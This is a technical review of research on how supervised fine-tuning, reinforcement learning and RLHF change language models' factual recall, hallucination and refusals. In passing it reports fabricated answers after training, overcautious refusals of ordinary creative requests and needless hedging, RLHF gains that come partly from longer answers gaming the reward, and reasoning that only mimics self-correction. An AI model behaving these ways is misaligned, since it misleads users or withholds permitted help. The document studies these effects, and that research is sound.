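|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

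In the last row, a model that had learned thousands of new facts gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had answered correctly with every prompt before this training. But at the peak, the same training set had done little harm. Its examples could teach the model how to answer a short question even though their facts were unfamiliar.

The second row bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis. All four training sets had the same format, but accuracy on other maybe-known facts was 69.9% after training on maybe-known facts and 60.1% after training on highly known ones. In this report's terms, training on maybe-known facts improved the model's access to its knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but they conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

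They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall with longer training. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly (58.7% × 61.8%), compared with 43% for the model that always answered. So it must have withheld some answers it would otherwise have got right, which is a small-scale example of the reverse case of Schulman's argument.

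These results all came from one model giving one-line answers, and few developers would make 50 passes through their data. But the basic result has been reproduced in other models, and in one later experiment it appeared after three passes. Researchers disagree about the cause.

### Interference between facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat the lost answers as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when they left the unknown facts out.

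On this account, a model stores similar subjects in similar ways, so learning a new fact about one disturbs what it has stored about the others. The damage should therefore depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones. Two rival explanations make different predictions. If the model were running out of capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subjects. If it were learning a general habit of guessing, any unfamiliar fact should do about as much harm as any other.

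To separate these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Its score on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after it learned a million with random identifiers.

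With 10,000 new places, the loss was 10.3 points for name-like places and 2.1 for random identifiers. Replacing one token of each invented name with a random one reduced the loss to 7.2 points, and replacing two reduced it to 3.8. The loss was larger for the kinds of invented places whose internal representations in the base model were more similar to those of real cities.

They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$ and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. One training step on a new subject $x$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x'$ by

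$$\delta_y(x') = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_x,\, k_{x'}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The first factor gives the strength of the push towards each answer, and the second determines which old subjects feel it. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two have similar representations. An identifier pushes just as hard, but has much less overlap with Milan. The formula is an idealisation, and the researchers use it to predict only the order of the effects and not their size.

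The results of two interventions fit this account. The first updated only the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model still learned the question format but learned only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones stayed at 93%. The second updated only the feed-forward part and gave an accuracy of 94% on the new facts and 78% on the old, both close to the results of ordinary training.

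The other was self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised the model in later training when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's, much as RLHF penalises departures from the reference model. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked far less well. The self-distillation result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the method would also hold back a habit of guessing.

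They repeated the comparison on 15,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Standard SFT lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from the highest level any run reached. Self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 points and got slightly better grades from a model judge. Compared with the base model, however, standard SFT lowered accuracy by only about 2.6 points. The problem looks much milder with realistic data than in the controlled experiments.

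### Attention to the subject of the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the model processes the question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them in preliminary training. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. The unknown facts were about the last 1,000 people, who did not appear in the preliminary training.

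After three passes on known facts alone, the model got 54.9% of the test people's birth years right. When the fine-tuning questions about birth years concerned unfamiliar people instead, it got 25.2%, while its answers about the other three attributes became only slightly worse. The damage depended mostly on whether a whole type of fact was new. A small number of unfamiliar birth years greatly reduced accuracy if the training set had no familiar ones, but much less if it also included familiar ones.

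To state someone's birth year, a model has to use the tokens of that person's name. Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to the name just before answering, and found that both this attention and the model's accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. The model may be basing its answers less on the name and more on the surrounding words. If so, training that restores attention to the name should bring back old answers, and errors should spread to questions with similar wording.

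The researchers tested the first prediction by saving some known facts for the end of training. With 20% known facts at the end, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Attention to the names also recovered. Ending with even 5% known facts helped. The improvement extended to types of fact that the final examples didn't cover, which suggests that the earlier training had impaired access to those facts rather than erased them.

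To test the second, they reworded their questions. Training on unfamiliar people with a question like "Is X's birth year an odd number?" reduced performance by 16.6% on average on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. The drop was 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording.

A more direct intervention penalised changes in the output of the attention layers. The model made fewer errors, but on some tests its attention to the names fell further, which casts some doubt on the claim that attention to the name is what matters. Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment adds to the doubt, since their model forgot just as much when its attention weights could not change. Weakened attention may result from interference elsewhere in the network. The two accounts are still compatible, as Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference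 may damage recall without deleting the fact.

### Learned guessing

Kaplan and colleagues take their random identifiers as evidence against learned guessing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still answer questions about ordinary names as before. A better reason to doubt that guessing explains the lost answers is that the model could answer those questions before fine-tuning, so it had no need to guess.

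Schulman was mainly worried about questions that a model can't answer. These experiments say little about that, because except in the "I don't know" variant, the models had no examples of abstaining to learn from. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, gave a model that option. They split the answers in a set of ordinary assistant examples into separate claims and counted a claim as known if the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall it consistently. Then they made three training sets from the same prompts. Each had 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers, and only the share of known claims in those answers differed. They asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

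| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported, when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. The other two were also trained on many answers that went beyond what the base model could recall, and they wrote biographies of people they could recall little about. Schulman's argument predicts this result, and interference between facts doesn't obviously explain it. The training answers in the first set were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 in the last set, and the researchers did not control for this.

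Interference and guessing therefore seem to cause different errors. New facts can disrupt answers that the model used to get right, and they can also make it more likely to guess when it should not answer. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised would reward this guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

### Fitting the examples to the model

If unfamiliar facts cause the trouble, developers could rewrite their training examples to include only what the base model can already recall. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, using 3,468 examples that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. One, FLAME, replaces the volunteers' answers to factual questions with the base model's own. Another, Evidence Rewrite, does the same but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. A third, UNIT-cut, keeps the volunteers' answers but deletes claims that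 the model considers improbable.

Recall Rewrite, their main proposal, also starts from the written answers. For each factual claim, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. If too little of a written answer remains, a refusal replaces it.

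The biographies show what each method gained and lost:

| Training data | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite was the most accurate, but the model refused to write half the biographies and made about half as many correct claims. Unsupported claims fell more sharply, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does. On a second test of 500 entities from computing, finance, culture and other fields, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, while the number of supported claims fell by about a quarter.

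UNIT-cut had a smaller tradeoff, removing about a third of the unsupported biographical claims while keeping almost all the correct ones. FLAME did not help, probably because a base model's own answers contain errors, and training on them may reinforce those errors.

FActScore, a common measure, overstates the benefit of Recall Rewrite. It averages the share of supported claims over all prompts and counts a refusal as fully supported, so Recall Rewrite scored 76.4 on biographies, against 34.1 for ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more cautious policy, not to better writing at the same coverage. However, most of the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up.

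Some of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were mistakes. On a mix of questions about real and invented concepts, it refused 66% of those about invented ones, up from 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were wrong. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing, which need hardly any facts. Its general abilities otherwise held up, with an average of 68.9 over four tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions, compared with 69.8 for ordinary SFT.

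Later stages of post-training can have a similar effect, so a model that makes up answers after SFT may no longer do so by the time it is released. Becker and colleagues tested the published versions of OLMo 3 7B and found that it refused 9 of the 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RLVR. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8%.

### Adding facts by restating them

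Fine-tuning can add facts if training goes on long enough. Kaplan and colleagues' model eventually reproduced about 95% of the 8,000 unknown answers. But they tested it with the same questions used in training, so it could have passed by memorising each question with its answer. A harder test is to teach a fact in one form and ask for it in another.

Dang and colleagues ran such a test while setting up their experiment, because they first had to teach the model about their invented people. They used continued pretraining, which means further training on plain text to predict the next token. Each person had a short biography stating the four facts. The researchers used 50 differently worded versions for each of the 1,000 people who would later appear in SFT, and between 5 and 50 for each of the 1,000 test people. The model trained on all this text once.

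SFT then taught the model to answer questions about the first group only. When asked about the second group, it got 54.9% of the birth years right, 65.0% of the death years, 51.9% of the subjects and 44.2% of the universities. It had seen these facts only in biographies. Random guessing would have been right about 2% of the time for subjects and universities, since there were 50 of each.

Weight updates can therefore add facts that a model can use in a new form. The limits that Gekhman and colleagues found come from the usual SFT data and procedure, in which each new fact appears in a single short question and answer. Every biography appeared in at least five versions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition.

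The new facts may also have displaced some old ones. After this training, the model correctly answered only 19.9% of a set of real-world questions, although Dang and colleagues had picked them from the highly known and maybe-known categories. The narrow format of the fine-tuning could also have lowered the score.

Continued pretraining doesn't prevent damage by itself, either. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues gave the model a second round of continued pretraining, on bare questions and answers. When the data included unfamiliar people's birth years, the model's accuracy on the birth years of familiar people was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% when all the facts were familiar. With ten times as much data, accuracy was 13.0% with the unfamiliar facts and 81.7% without them. Smaller batches, which mean more updates to the weights, also made the damage much worse, and the researchers concluded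 that the number of updates was probably what mattered.

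## Experiments that reward correct answers

A reward for correctness can reinforce only answers that the model itself produces, so any improvement on facts outside the training set probably comes from something the model already had. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, looked for such an improvement when the model answered without written reasoning, so that written reasoning could not explain any gain.

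### Rewarding bare answers

The questions were closed-book, so the model had no documents or search engine to consult. It was prompted to reply with only a single name, date or other entity. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each reply with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. Yang and colleagues trained mainly with GRPO, which here sampled five answers to each question, then made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all five answers are wrong, they receive the same score, so the model can't learn from them which answer to prefer.

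They trained Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three were already instruction-tuned, though the tables label the starting models "Base", so the experiment measures what this kind of reward adds to an existing assistant.

The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches), PopQA (many obscure entities) and SimpleQA (difficult by design). Yang and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 from each. To keep training facts out of the tests, they found the training questions most similar to each test question and had the judge decide whether any of them asked for the same fact. They removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions and 511 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA for this reason. They kept questions about the same person but a different detail.

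The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama:

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.54 | 30.15 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| SFT on reference answers | 62.35 | 29.45 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 65.21 | 36.70 | 27.75 | 5.52 |
| DPO | 64.40 | 30.48 | 24.49 | 5.11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.89 | 46.39 | 31.44 | 4.74 |

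Across the three models and four tests, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by an average of about 27% relative to the starting point. On Natural Questions, every model gained more than 53%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 34.64% to 49.61% on the same test. Replacing GRPO with PPO gave similar results.

SimpleQA was the exception. Llama and Qwen did slightly worse after training, and OLMo gained less than a point. All three started at around 4–5%, so most groups of five answers probably contained no correct one to reinforce.

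The other training methods helped less. SFT soon reproduced the training answers without doing much better on the test questions. DPO used pairs that contrasted the reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer, and it barely changed accuracy. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the model before this training also helped little, as expected if its most common answer is wrong.

### Which mistakes the training corrected

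Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and counted the correct ones. They call this count the fact's accessibility. They then checked how many test questions the trained model got right among those where the starting model's most probable answer was wrong.

On Natural Questions, training fixed about 52% of the failures where 9 to 16 of the 128 samples had been correct, and about 84% where at least 65 had been correct. Even where none had been correct, it fixed 6–13%. An answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 128 samples about 28% of the time, so a count of zero doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

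They also compared the models by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the starting models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts each, the trained and starting models scored nearly the same. To see why, suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 60%. The chance of success in one attempt rises by 59 percentage points, but the chance in 256 attempts was already 92%, so it can rise by only 8. We would therefore expect the gap to shrink with more attempts if training mostly promoted answers the model could already produce.

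Yang and colleagues found that the hardest questions were the most useful for training. They grouped the training questions by how often the model answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained separate models on equal numbers from each group. Questions with no correct samples made up about 18% of the full set, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on everything. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70%, and easier ones 31%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the gains from different groups must partly overlap.

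The reward on the hardest questions started near zero and rose steadily. Training went through the data eight times with five attempts per question each time, for a total of 40 attempts per question. Even if the model didn't improve during training, an answer with a probability of 1% would have a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 40 attempts. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was tiny ($\beta$ was 0.001), so in theory training could greatly raise the probability of a correct answer once the model had found it.

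### Access, answer form or refusals

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped the model recall facts it already knew and did not add new ones. The claim that it added no facts is well supported, because the reward contained none and the filtering removed test questions that shared a fact with the training set. A few test answers might be inferred from training answers, but this could hardly explain a gain of 16 points.

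The gain may not have come entirely from better access to facts. The convergence at 256 attempts is weak evidence that the models had stored the answers, because a model with that many guesses will sometimes name the right country or year by luck. The models might also have learned to phrase their answers the way the judge expected, or to refuse less often.

The check on the judge suggests that phrasing did matter. People marked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that people had rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to get wrong answers past it. But it rejected 11 answers from before training that people accepted, and 5 from after. Accuracy therefore rose from 45% to 59% according to the judge, but only from 56% to 64% according to people. In this sample, 6 points of the 14-point rise measured by the judge came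 from correct answers becoming easier to recognise.

The sample is too small to give a precise split. If the judge missed correct answers at the same rates for Llama on Natural Questions, Llama's true accuracy still rose by about 13 points, from about 38% to 50%.

Two other results suggest that phrasing was not the main cause. SFT on the reference answers should teach their form at least as well as a reward does, but it didn't improve Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions. However, SFT on unfamiliar facts can damage recall, which might have cancelled a gain from better phrasing. Yang and colleagues also tried a reward that accepted only the exact reference wording, which gives the model a much stronger incentive to match the form. It raised accuracy on Natural Questions by only 1 to 4 points, which they attribute to how rarely the model earned a reward under such a strict rule.

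On PopQA, supervised fine-tuning came within two points of reinforcement learning for all three models, and within 0.2 points for Qwen (22.07% against 22.27%). The models could therefore get most of whatever they gained on that test by imitating reference answers.

The gains carried over from one collection of questions to another, except where SimpleQA was involved. A model trained on trivia also got better at answering Google searches, so it had not just adapted to one style of question. However, all the tests required short answers and used the same judge, so a habit of giving short, easily graded answers would also carry over.

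Nobody counted refusals, so training may have only made the model more willing to answer. Suppose that a model replies "I don't know" 60% of the time, gives the right answer 15% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong names. Training that only stopped the refusals would make the right answer the most common one and produce much the same accessibility and pass@k results. It would have changed what the model states, not its access to the fact. Refusals were probably rare because the prompt required a single entity, but counting them would have settled the matter.

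### Letting the model reason first

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model to use reasoning to recall facts. They started from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to write out its reasoning. They suspected that it had learned to reason well in mathematics but not when recalling facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised its recall scores by about a point but did not improve its results on a set of competition mathematics problems.

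They then rewarded it for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. An exact match with a reference answer earned 1 point, and a longer answer that contained the reference earned half a point. They measured the results in two ways, which helps separate changes in the form of an answer from changes in access to knowledge. The strict score required an exact match. For the lenient score, another model extracted the answer from the reply, and the reply counted as correct if the extracted text contained a reference answer.

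| Test | Exact match, before and after | Lenient score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On the first three tests, between 63% and 78% of the improvement in exact matches disappears under the lenient score. Most of the improvement was therefore a change in form, which isn't surprising because the reward was twice as large for an exact match. Yang and colleagues' judge accepted other wordings, so this effect should be smaller in their figures.

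The lenient gains on the first three tests are smaller but statistically significant. SFT on the model's own correct reasoning produced a smaller gain, raising the lenient TriviaQA score to 63.8%. Some of the remaining gain on TriviaQA may come from facts that the training and test questions share. Another group of researchers, discussed below, objects that Ma and Hewitt's design cannot distinguish exposure to these facts in training from better access to what the model already knew. This objection applies less to the other three tests, where the gains were smaller.

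It is unclear what the model learned to do. Its reasoning grew only slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt did not think it looked better. In many of the cases where training corrected a mistake, the model simply mentioned the right answer earlier.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

A question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues studied this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), using three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so a better score with reasoning on can't come from additional stored facts.

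Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, often by more at high $k$ than at low $k$. It nearly doubled Qwen's score in some cases on a corrected version of SimpleQA. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a firm comparison.

Reasoning improves accuracy partly for a reason unrelated to its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with reasoning turned off, this filler raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model must have used the extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the text. On SimpleQA, adding more filler stopped helping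 after about 2,000 tokens and then lowered accuracy.

The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This worked better than filler of similar length. In the example about Nepal, Gemini answered incorrectly without reasoning but correctly when given its own list of the first nine kings.

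They attribute most of the benefit to these related facts. They base that conclusion on pass@k over many attempts. For a single attempt, most of the benefit seems to come from filler, because elsewhere in the paper ordinary reasoning scores 27.9% and 56.9% on the same two tests, only one or two points more than filler.

The related facts can also be false. In a search-assisted check on EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the reasoning with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%.

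Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their own definition of access. Thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not reliably recall directly. It helped most with rare facts and with questions that reversed the direction of the source text.

### Moving through stored hierarchies

Some facts belong to a formal system that a model can search step by step. Code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, an older classification of diagnoses and procedures, stands for replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. A model can try to recall this directly, or it can recall the chapter first, then the range of codes for bladder procedures, then the code. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* that reinforcement learning teaches models to use the step-by-step method.

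Zhang and colleagues first compared released models in pairs. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8% and DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary counterpart, scored 54.1%. When the prompt told both models to go through the hierarchy before answering, the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5, so DeepSeek-V3 must have stored much of what it needed. But the models in such pairs differ in more than reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of the training taught DeepSeek-R1 to search.

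For a controlled test, the researchers estimated which PopQA facts a model had seen in pretraining from how often a name and an answer appear close together in Dolma, a large public text collection. They trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions whose facts never appeared in Dolma and tested it on 208 whose facts appeared often. The model had previously failed all of these questions in three attempts, and the two sets covered different kinds of relation.

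After reinforcement learning, the model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same training questions. Because the test facts were unrelated to the training facts, this supports the idea that reinforcement learning improves a model's access to its knowledge in general. However, these percentages represent only about 21 questions and 2 questions. The reward also required only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in the reply, which could encourage a model to give several possible answers.

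Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method to find out which part of it mattered:

| Training method | Correct on the 208 test questions |
|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new answers for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with answers collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new answers once per pass through the data | 7.69% |
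| GRPO with new answers before every update | 10.1% |

The model improves mainly because it keeps learning from its own latest answers. Making wrong answers less likely, which GRPO does and SFT doesn't, added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues disagree, because in their experiments SFT on the model's own correct answers did much worse than GRPO. Their version of SFT collected new answers only once per pass, which may explain part of the disagreement. The 208-question test is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from making wrong answers less likely.

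The same paper shows how a model can learn to write as if it were searching for an answer without actually searching. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by SFT to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 37.5% on the medical codes, about the same as the ordinary instruction-tuned version (37.9%) and well below the reasoning version (48.2%). The researchers read 40 of its wrong answers. In 80% of them, the model wrote words like "wait", as if it were correcting itself, but never really gave up its first guess. Gudibande and colleagues found something similar in models that had copied ChatGPT's confident tone.

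### Form from examples, reasoning from rewards

If SFT is good at teaching form and reinforcement learning is good at improving content, the SFT examples may not need to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this on GSM8K with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model.

They planted errors in the worked solutions, carried each error through to the later steps, and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 361 versions of the data. As the share of corrupted solutions rose from none to all, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.61% to 13.80%. GRPO on correct problems then brought it back to about 60% in every case. (These scores are pass@2, so the model had two attempts at each problem.)

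Misra and colleagues also replaced the solutions with three-line examples that showed only a format. Some contained nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. GRPO after SFT on eight of these nonsense examples gave 69.30%, compared with 60.71% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions and 35.00% without SFT. Eight examples with correct sums gave 60.93%. Wrong arithmetic is unlikely to teach better than correct arithmetic, so the eight-point difference probably reflects variation between runs. Most of the other small sets of format-only examples also beat the full solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on one style of solution leaves the model less free to explore others.

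The eight examples gave the model a layout in which its own attempts could earn rewards, much as a little SFT prepared Raghavendra and colleagues' models for DPO. They can't have taught it arithmetic. The grading somewhat exaggerates the examples' value because it counted an answer only if it followed a special marker, which penalises a model that has never seen the format. With 32 attempts per problem, the model without SFT reached 80.1%, and the others were less than 10 points ahead.

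Misra and colleagues also report that accuracy after SFT hardly correlated with accuracy after GRPO. This result adds little, since accuracy after GRPO was nearly the same for all 361 versions, which left almost no variation to correlate with. The experiment used one very small model and one set of school problems.

Researchers still dispute whether RLVR can give a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable. Gekhman and colleagues summarise earlier work on mathematics and code, in which trained models usually beat their base models when each gets a few attempts but not when each gets many. This suggests that training concentrates on solutions the base model could already find. Yang and colleagues' results for factual recall follow the same pattern. However, Liu, Diao and colleagues claim in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the boundaries of reasoning, and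 Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding correct answers implicitly encourages correct reasoning. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. Raising each step to 95% brings that to 36%. This could be called greater reliability, because the model could already do every step, or a new ability, because it could not in practice solve the whole problem before. This ambiguity matters much less for a fact that fits in a word or two, and the evidence so far favours the view that rewards make stored facts easier to recall.

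## What human raters reward

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. About 57% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were questions or classification tasks. For open-ended requests, developers have to reward the responses people approve of.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they had done well on a test of spotting harmful answers. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison to save money. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

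The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the largest GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

The smaller model almost certainly stored fewer facts, so its advantage must have come from doing what the prompt asked. For example, given a French prompt requesting a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the largest GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, while an InstructGPT of the same size wrote the story. Prompting GPT-3 with examples probably made it do what was asked more often, which would explain why it did better in the second comparison.

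The evidence on truthfulness is mixed. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about twice as often as GPT-3. According to the results section, the improvement was small but significant, and the 1.3B InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at avoiding confident falsehoods, which requires a change in what the model states but no new facts.

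The largest improvement was on tasks like summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. The share of answers with invented content fell from 41% to 21%. The contractors judged this themselves, but they could check each answer against the prompt. Stored knowledge matters little in these tasks, so the model mainly got better at keeping to the facts in the prompt.

RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by adding ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning, so that training maximised

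$$\text{RLHF objective} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The mixture helped on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. A stronger penalty for leaving the SFT model worked less well, since it cost a lot of reward and never fully restored DROP or SQuAD.

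SQuAD and DROP supply the passage each question is about, so lower scores on them probably don't mean the model lost facts. It may have lost some reading skill, or the habit of answering in the form the tests expect. Pretraining text would help preserve both, so we can't tell from the remedy which one the model lost.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows. If so, that instruction made the model sound less confident about a question it could easily answer.

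### Length

RLHF usually makes answers longer. To find out how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from the added length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA 7B models with RLHF on three sets of preference data. They sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards from before and after training within each bin. Answers in the same bin are nearly the same length, so length can explain hardly any of the improvement there. The researchers attributed the rest of the overall gain in reward to the shift towards longer answers.

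They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length. It gave the highest reward to answers of a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The last two columns of the table show how often simulated raters preferred each trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

| Data | Source of the preferences | Average length, before and after RLHF | Reward gain due to length | Wins with ordinary reward | Wins with length reward |
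|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | Human raters | 100 → 230 tokens | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Users' upvotes | 203 → 257 tokens | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | Prompts for better and worse answers | 59 → 94 tokens | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The 98% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. A run with a stronger penalty kept the answers shorter, but length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

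The simulated raters were language models, which may also like long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the SFT model ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to be more descriptive to write longer answers.

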